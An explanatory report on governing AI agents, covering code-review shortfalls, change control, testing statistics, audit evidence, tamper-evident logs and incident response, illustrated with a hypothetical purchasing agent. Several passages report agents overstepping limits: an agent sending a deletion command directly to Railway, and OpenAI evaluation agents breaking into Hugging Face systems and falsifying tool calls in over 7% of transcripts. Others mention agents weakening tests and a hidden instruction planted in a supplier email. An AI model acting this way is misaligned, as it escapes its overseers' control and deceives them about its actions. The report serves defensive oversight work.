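People reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. As with other forms of approval fatigue, the record doesn't show whether reviewers read a change carefully before silently approving it.

The usual quality measures changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) declined slightly, but a problem leads to a revert only if somebody notices it and chooses to undo the change instead of correcting it.

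The study estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Developers may have been fixing old bugs faster or fixing new bugs that AI had introduced, and the data don't show which. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature. This is mildly reassuring, but it doesn't show which code caused the bugs.

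The study is good evidence that human review capacity can fall behind, even at a company that adopts AI enthusiastically and doesn't limit spending on the tools. It found no sign of a sudden drop in quality, but it doesn't show that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because security holes and code that nobody understands may take longer to cause visible trouble.

Other data suggest a weaker effect. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. The review rate stayed at about 80% for pull requests without detectable AI use and was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. The gap disappeared when results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Among contributors the paper classes as fleet operators, the review rate fell below 30%. In a fixed set of active repositories,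 the rate for fleet operators was 40%, compared with about 50% for the group in early 2024.

Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on how often changes made with AI skip review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) calculated a rate for each project, so that the largest projects wouldn't dominate, and found that the median project merged almost nothing without review. Projects that skipped reviews did so for 69% of agents' changes to tests but only 25% of their bug fixes. The paper interprets this as sorting changes by perceived risk. Skipping review of tests is questionable, though, because an agent that weakens a test may get its next faulty change through.

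A company can estimate a shortage of review time before it happens. If 310 pull requests arrive each week and each takes 20 minutes to review properly, the company needs about 103 hours of review. Fifteen reviewers with five hours each can provide 75, so the company has to find another 28 hours, slow the agents down or let some changes through without human review. He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review, and setting targets for the number and thoroughness of human reviews.

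### What counts as a change to an agent?

The purchasing agent can also change without anyone touching the purchasing system. Under CM-3, each organisation decides which changes to control, and that decision is less obvious for an agent than for conventional software. NIST proposes to cover single-agent and multi-agent systems in its overlays, which adapt the catalogue's controls to AI. Until NIST completes those overlays, operators have to write their own lists of changes to control.

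*The Integrator Advantage* would apply change management to prompts, models, tools and retrieval sources (the documents an agent searches for information). Memory and permissions should be included too, because either can alter what the agent does.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible control |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the vendor updates the model but keeps its name | request a fixed version |
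| System prompt | "cheapest" becomes "best value" | approve each edit |
| Tools | a catalogue search starts returning prices without tax | allow only tested versions |
| Memory | the agent stores a note that Brightwell delivers late | restrict what it may store and save copies |
| Data sources | Alder uploads a catalogue in a new format | approve each source and check its format |
| Permissions | the ceiling rises from EUR 5,000 to EUR 7,500 | approve each increase |

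Memory and data change too often for a person to approve every update, so the company can approve rules for them. For example, a purchasing agent might be free to remember delivery times but not payment instructions from a supplier's email. If a coding agent proposes a new system prompt for the purchasing agent, someone who doesn't direct the coding agent must approve it.

The assessment should also cover other systems that use the agent's work. ITSM.tools recommends recording these dependencies in a configuration management database, an inventory of systems and their connections. Suppose a new prompt tells the agent to combine small orders into one weekly order. Every order may be correct, but a finance program that relies on daily orders could start producing badly wrong spending forecasts.

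Unannounced vendor updates are particularly difficult to manage because nobody at the company requests them. Many model names refer to the current version, so the same name can refer to a different model next month. With version pinning, the company requests one specific version until it decides to switch. The company should also log the version, which is easy to overlook. He and colleagues studied a company that recorded its developers' AI spending and lines of AI-written code but not which model they used, so the researchers couldn't tell when anyone switched models.

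A company that pins its agent to one version of a model may miss fixes for known weaknesses, and the vendor will probably withdraw that version eventually. The vendor may also change filters or other software around the pinned model. The company can look for such changes by running the same test orders every night and comparing the results, but small shifts will be hard to distinguish from ordinary randomness. Whether the company gets advance notice of updates depends on its contract with the vendor.

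Since the parts affect one another, the company should test and approve them as a combination. A release record with invented values might look like this:

```json
{
  "agent": "purchasing",
  "version": "4.2",
  "model": "vendor-model-2026-09-14",
  "system_prompt": "sha256:71bd...0ae",
  "tools": {
    "catalogue-search": "2.3.1",
    "purchase-orders": "5.0.4"
  },
  "memory_snapshot": "2026-10-30T22:00Z",
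  "sources": ["approved-catalogues", "contract-database"],
  "ceiling_eur": 5000,
  "previous_version": "4.1"
}
```

If the company updates the catalogue search to 2.4.0, it has a new combination to test, even though the model and prompt are the same.

### How much does a clean test prove?

A regression test checks whether a new version still handles cases that the previous one handled correctly. For the purchasing agent, the cases might include a duplicate request, an order just over the limit and a supplier's email with a hidden instruction. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend testing agents in a sandbox before production. A simulated purchasing system would let the company inspect the orders without sending any. The test should check the supplier, amount and delivery address rather than the wording of the agent's messages, which may differ each time.

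One run per test case isn't enough, because an agent can pass once and fail the next time. Small differences between versions can also be due to chance. Suppose the old version passed 290 of 300 runs and the new one passed 284. If both were equally reliable and the runs were independent, a gap at least this large would appear more than one time in five.

For serious failures, the company may require a run of tests with no failures at all. If the agent's true failure rate is p, the probability of n clean independent runs is:

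(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result a 95% upper bound.

| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
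| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

Even after 300 runs without a failure, the agent's true failure rate could still be 1%. If it places 100 orders a day, that could mean one bad order a day. The company might accept that if the error is a chair in the wrong colour, but not if it is a payment to a fraudster. Ruling out rarer failures takes many more runs.

The 95% means that an agent with a 1% failure rate would pass the 300-run test only about 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that this particular agent has a 95% chance of being safe. If the company tests twenty versions with that failure rate over a few years, it should expect about one to pass by luck.

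One failure in 300 runs raises the upper bound to about 1.6%. The team can correct the prompt and rerun the failed case, but it can't count the other 299 runs towards the new version, because the correction may change the results in those cases too.

The calculation also assumes that the test orders are a random sample of the agent's real work. Running ten cases thirty times each gives 300 runs but little evidence about an eleventh case. Suppose 2% of real orders involve a supplier with new bank details, and the agent mishandles all of them. If the tests include no such order, the agent can pass all 300 and still fail on 2% of its real work. Attackers look for inputs that cause failures, so the bound doesn't limit how often a prompt injection will succeed.

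Even a representative test can become outdated when the environment changes. Suppose the agent fails on 0.1% of orders from ordinary catalogues and 20% of orders from catalogues in a new format. At the time of the test, only 1% of orders use the new format:

0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%

An agent with this failure rate has about a 41% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. Then two large suppliers adopt the new format, which now accounts for 30% of orders:

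0.70 × 0.1% + 0.30 × 20% ≈ 6.1%

The failure rate has risen twentyfold, although the model, prompt and tools are the same. The earlier bound of 1% was correct for the old mix of orders but not for the new one. A company therefore needs to repeat its tests when either the agent or its work changes.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that many security evaluations of agents are sensitive to minor changes in meaning, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real conditions. They recommend varying the tools, the available resources, the presence of other agents and the timing of the evaluation. That makes a test more informative, but it leaves fewer of the 300 runs for each kind of situation.

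### Limited release and rollback

A limited release tests the new version on a small share of real work, which limits the damage it can do but makes a low failure rate slow to measure. If the purchasing agent places 100 orders a day and the new version handles 5% of them, it will take 60 days to complete 300 orders.

The company can get results sooner by running the new version in shadow mode, where it receives every real request but can't place orders or send messages. The old version keeps doing the work, and the team compares the orders the two versions propose. This produces 300 cases in three days, though someone has to judge which proposals are wrong. Shadow mode also misses problems that arise only after the agent acts, such as mishandling a supplier's reply to its email. A short limited release after the shadow run can reveal some of those.

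The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend versioning and rollback mechanisms that return an agent to known good behaviour. For the purchasing agent, this means restoring the whole tested combination, because restoring the old prompt while keeping the new catalogue search may create a combination that nobody has tested. If the faulty version stored notes in memory, they can also mislead the old version, so the team has to restore an earlier copy of the memory or check what has changed since that copy was saved.

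A rollback doesn't cancel orders that have already gone to suppliers, and it may fail completely if the vendor has withdrawn the old model. Another option, from the agencies' advice on phased deployment, is to reduce the agent's autonomy and access after failures. The company could lower the purchasing agent's ceiling from EUR 5,000 to EUR 300, or have the agent draft orders for a buyer to place. It could then raise the ceiling in steps as the replacement version passes its tests.

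## What records would show that the controls worked?

An auditor reviewing the company's EUR 5,000 approval rule would check whether its design is sound and whether it operated throughout the period under review. The design is sound if the rule, working as described, would prevent unapproved large orders. A rule that checks each order separately fails this test, because an agent could split a EUR 7,200 order into two orders below the limit. If an engineer switched the check off for two days in March, the rule did not operate throughout the period, even if its design was sound.

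An auditor can't answer either question from the company's purchasing policy. One company could enforce its approval rule with a gateway that holds the order, another could paste the same rule into the agent's system prompt, and their policy documents would be identical. This mattered less with human buyers, because an auditor could interview a few, look at some signed forms and reasonably assume that the rest of the year was similar. An agent's behaviour on the day of the audit is weaker evidence about March, when it may have had a different model or prompt. Koch similarly argues that an organisation can satisfy official frameworks while its deployed agent lacks meaningful runtime controls.

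The auditor needs control evidence, meaning records from which a third party can check that a control existed and worked.

### From a requirement to its evidence

Koch's translation method starts with a requirement from a standard or an internal policy. Someone rewrites it in the seven-element form, judges whether a program could enforce it while the agent runs, assigns it to one or more layers, and names the evidence and the owner. The governance layer sets thresholds and exceptions. The design layer determines which tools and credentials the agent has. The runtime layer checks or stops individual actions, and the assurance layer covers audits and monitoring.

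The table applies this to the purchasing agent. The requirements, layers and evidence follow Koch, and most of the owners are invented.

| Requirement | Main layers | Evidence | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only approved suppliers receive orders | design, runtime | signed trace of the supplier check, the decision and the order | procurement |
| Orders above EUR 5,000 need approval | runtime | approval token, requester, time, unalterable log | procurement |
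| The agent reaches only the systems it needs | design, runtime | scopes issued, access log, log of refused requests | IT security |
| Supplier ranking is fair and open to challenge | design, assurance, human review | audit reports, explanation template, register of exceptions | head of procurement |
| Every order is attributable and replayable | runtime, assurance | full trace of tool calls, results and policy decisions | finance systems |

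An empty log of refused requests may mean that the agent stayed within its limits all year or that the check was off. To find out which, the company can send a harmless request each week that the system should refuse, and keep the result. A record can also show that a check ran as designed even though the design was wrong. Koch therefore wants reviewers to ask whether the translated control preserves the meaning of the original requirement.

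*Beyond Task Success*, which Koch wrote with Joshua Wellbrock, turns similar criteria into a test. An automatic check needs an observable event (O), a decidable rule (D) and time to intervene (T). If any of these is missing, the test asks whether someone could later reconstruct the evidence (A, for attestability):

enforce at runtime if O ∧ D ∧ T

rely on audit if A ∧ ¬(O ∧ D ∧ T)

Suppose Ruth Doyle tells the agent to choose the best value among several quotes. "Best value" is too vague for an automatic check, but a reviewer could assess the choice afterwards if the company kept the rejected quotes. The requirement therefore determines what to record. If nobody could reconstruct the choice afterwards, the company would have to rely on how it built the system or on a person's judgement at the time.

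### The record of one order

*Beyond Task Success* also proposes a "minimum action-evidence bundle", a set of seven elements that an agent's action should leave behind if it changes something outside the agent. On 3 November 2026, say, Doyle asks the purchasing agent for 24 meeting-room chairs from Brightwell at EUR 300 each. The total is EUR 7,200, so the order waits for the finance manager, Paul Renner. Its record might look like this:

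```json
{
  "authority": {
    "user": "ruth.doyle",
    "agent": "spiffe://example.com/agent/purchasing",
    "agent_version": "4.2",
    "task_grant": "grant-3391"
  },
  "policy": {
    "rule": "order-limit-5000",
    "rule_version": 12,
    "decision": "escalate"
  },
  "state_before": {
    "supplier_list": "sha256:5d20...e17",
    "budget": "sha256:a84f...09b",
    "read_at": "2026-11-03T09:14:07Z"
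  },
  "action": {
    "tool": "purchase-orders 5.0.4",
    "operation": "create",
    "supplier": "Brightwell",
    "items": "24 meeting-room chairs",
    "amount": "7200.00 EUR",
    "deliver_to": "head office",
    "order_hash": "sha256:c3f8...71d"
  },
  "mediation": {
    "approval": "approval-58240",
    "approver": "paul.renner",
    "screen_shown": "sha256:0be6...a52",
    "outcome": "approved unchanged",
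    "decided_at": "2026-11-03T09:41:52Z"
  },
  "effect": {
    "purchase_order": "PO-104882",
    "supplier_confirmation": "BW-77120"
  },
  "trace": {
    "trace_id": "run-6f19",
    "log_entry": 88213,
    "previous_hash": "sha256:e91a...3c4"
  }
}
```

The seven parts correspond to the paper's elements, but the values and the choice of writers in the next table are illustrative.

| Part | Question it answers | Writer |
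|---|---|---|
| `authority` | Who acted, for whom and with what rights? | authorisation server |
| `policy` | Which version of which rule applied, and what did it decide? | policy decision point |
| `state_before` | What did the supplier list and budget contain at the time? | purchasing system |
| `action` | What exactly was the agent about to do? | gateway |
| `mediation` | Did a person approve, change or override it? | approval service |
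| `effect` | What happened outside the agent? | purchasing system |
| `trace` | Where is the rest of the run, and is this record intact? | log service |

Suppose the company drops Brightwell from its approved list in January, and an auditor reviews the November order in June. The order would look like a violation if the auditor checked it against the current list. The `supplier_list` value identifies the version that applied in November, but it is only a fingerprint, and the list can't be reconstructed from it. The company therefore has to keep old versions of the list so that the auditor can find the one that matches.

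The times show a possible weakness in the control. The purchasing system read the budget at 09:14, and Renner approved the order at 09:41. Another order could have used up the budget in those 27 minutes, so the system should check the budget again before placing the order and record the second result.

The `screen_shown` field goes slightly beyond the minimum bundle. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for running agents, treats a human decision as separate evidence and would record the approver's authority, the information they saw and any changes they made. If the screen omitted the delivery address, the auditor would know that Renner couldn't have checked it. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) would also give auditors the version of the agent's harness, the software around the model, because it can change what the agent does.

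An auditor can also work backwards from the `effect` field, starting with Brightwell's invoice and looking for the matching record. This can uncover an order that has no record, which the auditor couldn't find by looking only at the company's records.

Both of Koch's papers are untested proposals, and since they share an author, their agreement adds little support. *Beyond Task Success* predicts that companies that keep complete bundles for risky actions will resolve disputes more cheaply, and replay more of what happened, than companies that log only final outputs. Researchers could test this by giving two groups of auditors the same fifty disputed orders, one group with the full bundles and the other with ordinary logs, and comparing their speed and accuracy. The trial should also measure the cost of producing the records, which the prediction leaves out.

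### Did the rule work all year?

The record of the chairs shows that the rule worked once. To check the whole year, the auditor can take every order above EUR 5,000 from the purchasing system and look for an earlier approval with the same fingerprint. Suppose 209 of the 212 orders have one. The agent placed two of the other three in March, while the check was off, and Renner approved the third 20 minutes after it had gone to the supplier.

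Auditors often test manual approvals by sampling, because checking every paper form takes too long. A random sample of 25 of these 212 orders would have about a 68% chance of missing all three exceptions. With structured records, software can match all 212. The auditor should still review the history of the rule itself. If somebody raised the limit to EUR 50,000 for a weekend and no large order arrived, all the orders would match even though the control had been ineffective.

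Matching approvals can't show whether Renner read the orders, so the auditor should also ask for the results of the company's fake orders.

### Why the agent should not write its own record

An auditor can't rely on the purchasing agent's own summary of its actions to show that it did nothing else, even if the summary is accurate. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) explains why. If the agent placed an unapproved order and left it out of its log, and no other system recorded the order, the records would be the same as if the agent had never placed it. No method of examining those records could tell the auditor whether the violation occurred.

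If the log shows an order and a complete list of grants contains no permission for it, the auditor can conclude that a violation occurred, provided the agent doesn't invent actions, which the paper assumes. But a log that an agent writes about itself can't rule out a violation.

The remedy is a record from a component that the agent doesn't control. The paper's examples are a mail gateway and an authorisation server that other teams run. In the chairs order, these components are the gateway and the purchasing system. The gateway's log is complete only if every order has to pass through the gateway. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion command straight to Railway, so a gateway log inside PocketOS would have missed it. Railway's own log would have been a better place to look.

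Approvals need a record that is independent of the agent's software. If only that software records that Renner approved the chairs, an auditor can't distinguish a genuine approval from a false entry. The independent record also needs to include the amount, to show what he approved.

Independence is a matter of degree. If the same administrator manages the agent, the gateway and the log, that person can alter all three. *When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that a record should name the validator and the source of its evidence, and state how separate the validator is from the agent and any assumptions the two share, rather than simply label an action "verified".

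Someone also has to be responsible for the records when agents from several companies are involved. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says developers should build the logging and deployers should configure and protect it. Whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, has to keep the records coherent across organisations.

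### How a log can reveal tampering

An independent log is still vulnerable if someone can edit it later. An append-only log accepts new entries but offers no operation for changing or deleting old ones. Someone who controls the storage may still be able to alter or delete entries, so the log also needs a way to reveal tampering.

A hash chain does this by including the previous entry's fingerprint, or hash, in the calculation of the next one:

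hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the new record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the function that computes the hash. Changing an old record changes its hash and every later one.

A simplified example shows the effect. The code starts at 0. For each order, the system multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the amount in euros and keeps the last three digits. In this example, someone later changes the EUR 7,200 order to EUR 4,900 to hide a missing approval.

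| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Altered amount | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,200 | 200 | 4,200 | 200 |
| 2 | 7,200 | 600 | 4,900 | 300 |
| 3 | 300 | 500 | 300 | 400 |

The third order is the same in both versions, but its code has changed from 500 to 400. With only a thousand possible codes, a forger could easily find an altered order that produces the original codes. A real hash such as SHA-256 has so many possible values that finding such an order is infeasible.

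The forger could instead replace all the hashes after the altered entry, and the new chain would be consistent. To detect this, the company can send the latest hash every hour to an outside party, such as its auditor, who doesn't need to see the orders. If the company later presents a chain that doesn't lead to the 10:00 hash, somebody has altered an entry from before 10:00. The saved hash also shows whether someone has removed entries from the end of the log, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes anchoring agents' audit trails on a blockchain, where no single company should be able to change them. For an internal purchasing log, a copy with the auditor is simpler and probably sufficient.

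Entries made since the last saved hash can still be altered. In a 1997 report that *Agent Flight Recorder* cites, Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee developed forward integrity, a property that protects earlier entries from a later intruder. The logging system authenticates entries with a secret key, regularly derives a new key from it, and deletes the old one. An intruder who takes over the system at 15:00 gets only the current key and can't forge entries from earlier periods.

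None of these methods corrects a false entry or adds a missing one. If the gateway never received an order, the hash chain will preserve a log without it.

*NovaFabric* (2026) combines several of these ideas in a design for what it calls audit-grade evidence, as opposed to the ordinary traces that many monitoring tools already collect. The design captures an agent's run in a portable file, seals the file so that changes can be detected, and can export a bundle that an auditor verifies offline, without having to trust the company's own dashboard.

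### Why stated reasons are not enough

The Singapore document also recommends recording an agent's reasoning traces, including the plans it rejected and how the information it retrieved influenced it. These traces can provide useful leads. If the agent wrote "Brightwell's prices rise on Friday" before choosing Brightwell, an investigator should look for the source of that claim.

The written reasoning doesn't establish why the agent chose Brightwell, though. A language model has no dependable record of its internal calculations, so its explanation may leave out something that affected the choice or include something that didn't. This is particularly likely when someone asks for the explanation afterwards, because the model can construct a plausible story from the log. The record should therefore label the explanation as the agent's statement and keep it separate from facts that other systems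 recorded.

An experiment provides better evidence. Suppose the company reruns the chairs task 50 times with Brightwell's sentence about rising prices and 50 times without it. If the agent chooses Brightwell 41 times with the sentence and 22 times without it, the sentence clearly influences the choice under those conditions. It still may not have been decisive on 3 November, since the agent often chose Brightwell without it.

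### Replay, storage and privacy

Koch's requirement that every action be replayable needs a careful definition. The company should be able to repeat the policy decision exactly, because version 12 of the rule must give the same answer for the same order, but it usually can't do the same for the agent's decision, even if the vendor still offers the same model. Running the model again shows only what it might do now. The company can instead replay the recorded model outputs and tool results through the surrounding software to check whether the controls would respond as they did before.

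In slides on incident preparation, Amazon Web Services (2026) reports that customers lack the AI-specific records they would need, such as prompts, model version history and traces of agents' decisions. AWS sells logging services and gives no figures for how common this problem is, but it is clearly right to warn that evidence a company doesn't collect won't exist later.

Saving everything soon produces large logs. If the purchasing agent takes 400 actions a day and each produces a 3-kilobyte record like the one above, the records take up about 440 megabytes a year. If each action also involves five calls to the model, with 100 kilobytes of text per call, the full text takes up 73 gigabytes a year. Forty such agents would produce about 2.9 terabytes a year. Most companies could afford the storage, but finding the relevant passage would be harder.

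*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* would reduce the volume of records by requiring standard traces for low-risk actions and fuller evidence for high-risk ones. But people might not recognise a harmful sequence of small steps until the details of the early ones are gone. The company could keep the short record of every action for several years and the full text for 90 days, or longer for large orders, which would work for problems that somebody notices within 90 days.

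The full text is also the most sensitive part, because it may contain employees' home addresses, suppliers' confidential prices and emails from people who don't know that an AI agent is reading them. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a NIST workshop identified a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and tool records for investigations and protecting the information in them. NIST may update its log-management guidance, SP 800-92, or add resources to it, but the road map sets no deadlines.

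*When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends records that are tamper-evident enough for audit and minimal enough for privacy, with access based on each person's role. Renner might see the consequential steps of an order, while an auditor might see the policy versions and overrides. A supplier's employee would see only the action that affected them, the basis claimed for it, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

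Deletion is harder to reconcile with an append-only log. Erasing a home address from an entry, for example, breaks the hash chain. If the company instead keeps the address in a separate store and puts only its hash in the log, it can delete the address and the chain will still verify. But a plain hash of an address isn't safe, because someone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for a match. The company should add a long random value to the address before hashing, store the two together and delete both at the same time. *NovaFabric* includes evidence of redactions in its sealed files, so that a reader can distinguish an authorised removal from tampering.

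### NIST's planned overlays

No official list yet specifies which of these records an agent should produce. NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue includes a control for event logging, AU-2, but each organisation chooses which events to log. A control overlay can make such choices for a particular kind of system. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that an overlay selects controls from the catalogue and can modify them, add guidance or set values for the parts left open. NIST hasn't published an overlay for agents, but one for a purchasing agent might require AU-2 to cover every tool call, refusal, approval and change of permissions.

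NIST (2025) released a concept paper for the project in August 2025. NIST (2026) set out the planned volumes in an annotated outline in January:

| Report | Subject |
|---|---|
| NISTIR 8605 | overview and methodology |
| NISTIR 8605A | using and fine-tuning predictive AI |
| NISTIR 8605B | adapting and using generative AI |
| NISTIR 8605C | security controls for AI developers |
| NISTIR 8605D | using single-agent and multi-agent systems |

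The schedule has slipped. NIST originally aimed to issue a public draft of the first use case early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. In the January outline, it moved the drafts of the overview and volume A to April to June 2026 and planned to finish the series in 2027, "pending available resources". NIST was still drafting both documents on 5 May, according to its *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026). Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, was last updated on 20 October 2026 and lists the concept paper and the outline, but no public draft of any volume. Since the agent volume comes last in the planned order, completion in 2027 looks optimistic.

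The outline gives some idea of what to expect, although it covers predictive AI rather than agents. It adds explanation to all eleven of its sample controls and suggests a value for an open parameter in one, but changes none of their requirements. It assumes the organisation has already implemented NIST's baseline controls for moderate-impact systems, so a company without basic logging would have to establish it first. The agent volume may need larger changes, and NIST will draw on more than 500 responses to a separate request for information about agent security.

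Those responses largely favour this approach. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found widespread agreement that existing security practices remain relevant but need adapting for agents. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems* found that extending current frameworks was the most common position, and that Amazon and Microsoft were among those who supported it. So overlays would have support from the companies expected to use them, but this isn't evidence that overlays would prevent failures.

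The overlays will be voluntary, and an organisation may adopt all or part of them. They could still make audits easier because NIST intends them to work with SP 800-53A, its guide to assessing controls. If an overlay specified that AU-2 must include refused tool calls, an auditor could have the agent attempt a forbidden order and check that the log recorded the refusal. Until then, the company and its auditor should agree on the list of events before the audit period begins, because neither can recover entries that were never logged.

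## How does incident response change when the actor is an agent?

Suppose the purchasing agent orders EUR 4,800 of toner from Alder every working day from 2 to 12 November 2026. Each order is below the EUR 5,000 limit, goes to an approved supplier and carries a valid token in Ruth Doyle's name. The company does not limit total spending per supplier. On 12 November, a warehouse worker asks why the corridor is full of toner. By then the agent has spent EUR 43,200, and it will probably order more the next day.

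The standard US guide to handling such events is NIST SP 800-61 Revision 3, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025). It replaced a 2012 version and follows the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, while Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself, according to CISO Insights' *Integrating Incident Response*. The organisation then uses what it learned to improve all six.

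The guide omits detailed response procedures. Industrial Cyber's *NIST releases SP 800-61r3 draft on cybersecurity incident response recommendations* reports that NIST considered it impractical to maintain them in a static document, because they change often and differ between organisations. The guide's six functions apply to agents unchanged, but each operator has to write its own procedures. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want operators to test those procedures before an agent is compromised.

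### Detecting harmful actions that look authorised

Security alarms often respond to failed logins, unknown accounts or refused requests. The toner orders involve none of these, so the logs look legitimate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend alerts for when an agent's behaviour differs from its stated intentions, and independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's reports with system logs. In the toner case, the agent's task list might contain "restock toner" once while the purchasing system contains nine orders.

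Unusual behaviour is common, though, and most of it is harmless. Suppose the agent takes 12,000 actions a month, one of which is harmful. An alarm catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones, or about 120 a month. The chance that a given alert is real is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 120) ≈ 0.7%

Staff who receive four false alerts a day will soon stop investigating them. The company could require a second signal, such as a mismatch with the stock records, before it pages anyone. If that signal also catches 90% of harmful actions, wrongly flags 2% of ordinary ones and errs independently of the first, the chance becomes:

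0.81 / (0.81 + 2.4) ≈ 25%

One alert in four is worth getting up for. The price is that the combined alarm misses 19% of harmful actions instead of 10%.

The AI platform Hugging Face also combined signals to detect the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a system in which a language model sorts security signals, and says that correlating those signals revealed the intrusion. The agents had spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

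### Malfunction, manipulation or misuse?

Triage is the initial sorting of an incident by likely cause and urgency. The toner orders have at least three possible explanations:

| Explanation | What may have happened | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | the agent mistook a quarterly quantity for a daily one | nothing it read told it to order daily, and it repeats the error in tests |
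| Outside manipulation | an email from Alder contained a hidden instruction | the instruction appears in the agent's input before the first order |
| Insider misuse | Doyle asked for daily orders in return for a favour from Alder | her messages and the task grants she approved |

All three would leave the same token in Doyle's name, and they can overlap. For example, Doyle might have forwarded Alder's email in good faith, or an honest but ambiguous email might have triggered a malfunction.

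Hugging Face had even less information when it disclosed the breach, and didn't know whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted model that anyone can download. The agents came from an OpenAI evaluation of hacking ability and were looking for a way to pass it. Fortune (2026) reports that they weren't acting with malicious intent, although their behaviour looked like an attack from the outside.

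Whatever their intent, Hugging Face first had to close the entry points, rebuild the affected machines and replace stolen credentials. A company should likewise stop its agent without waiting for an explanation. The explanation matters more afterwards, when the company decides what to repair, whom to inform and whether Doyle should keep her access.

### Containing an agent in the right order

Disabling the purchasing agent's account may not stop it. Existing tokens can remain valid for a few minutes, sub-agents have identities of their own, and a scheduler may start the agent again the next morning. One workable order is:

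1. Block the agent and its sub-agents at the policy decision point, so that their next actions fail even with valid tokens.
2. Make the authorisation server refuse new tokens and token exchanges for them.
3. Revoke existing tokens and keys, and replace any other credentials the agent could read.
4. List the running sub-agents from the record of issued identities, and stop each one.
5. Suspend queued and scheduled jobs, automatic retries, and approvals that the agent hasn't yet used.
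6. Make the agent's memory and shared storage read-only, then copy them.
7. Search for accounts, keys and programs that the agent created. Record them and remove them.

If the company revoked tokens before step 2, the agent could request new ones. If the company instead skipped step 1 and stopped issuing tokens at 14:02, an agent with a token valid until 14:05 could keep ordering for three minutes. At one order every ten seconds, it could place 18 more orders, worth up to EUR 90,000 in total.

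The incident response procedure should cover an agent's memory, because another agent might read a corrupted note there after the first agent has stopped. Other agents can still read the note in a read-only copy, so the company should also cut off their access to that copy.

Stopping an agent abruptly can leave work half done. A purchasing agent may have cancelled an order of desks but not placed the replacement, so someone has to go through its open tasks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend designs that keep some functions running when others fail. For example, the company could let the agent keep comparing prices while human buyers place the orders.

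The person on call should be able to stop an agent without finding its owner. Stopping a purchasing agent for an hour by mistake does little harm. But if an agent runs something that cannot safely stop, the company has to decide beforehand which functions to keep running and who will take over the rest. A drill can then measure the time between the alert and the agent's last successful action, which is more useful than the time it takes to disable an account.

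### Preserving the evidence

Restarting an agent can erase its current context (the text the model is working from) and the files in its sandbox. Responders often want to restart a faulty system at once, but they should copy the context and files first because the routine logs may not include everything an investigator needs.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) recommend in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that developers and deployers keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and the software around it. They also list the exact versions, settings such as the one that controls randomness, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. For the toner orders, this means keeping the shopping basket and the catalogue as the agent received them, along with Alder's emails, the system prompt and the model version.

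The vendor may hold part of the evidence for a limited time. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers no-storage agreements. Under the 30-day default, the vendor's record of the 2 November toner order would be deleted on 2 December, so the company should ask the vendor to preserve it on the day somebody notices the toner. A company with a no-storage agreement has to keep its own copy from the start.

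The Hugging Face breach shows that even extensive records can be difficult to use. For the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' activity. More than 7% contained tool calls that the agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases found were small and obvious tests. Most transcripts were also missing a little activity, partly because resets of the agents' environments had erased it. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to reconstruct the times and check their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

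The transcripts were too long to read in full, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Those agents made errors and poor judgements, some of which went unnoticed for a while. Hugging Face also used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and estimates that this took hours instead of days.

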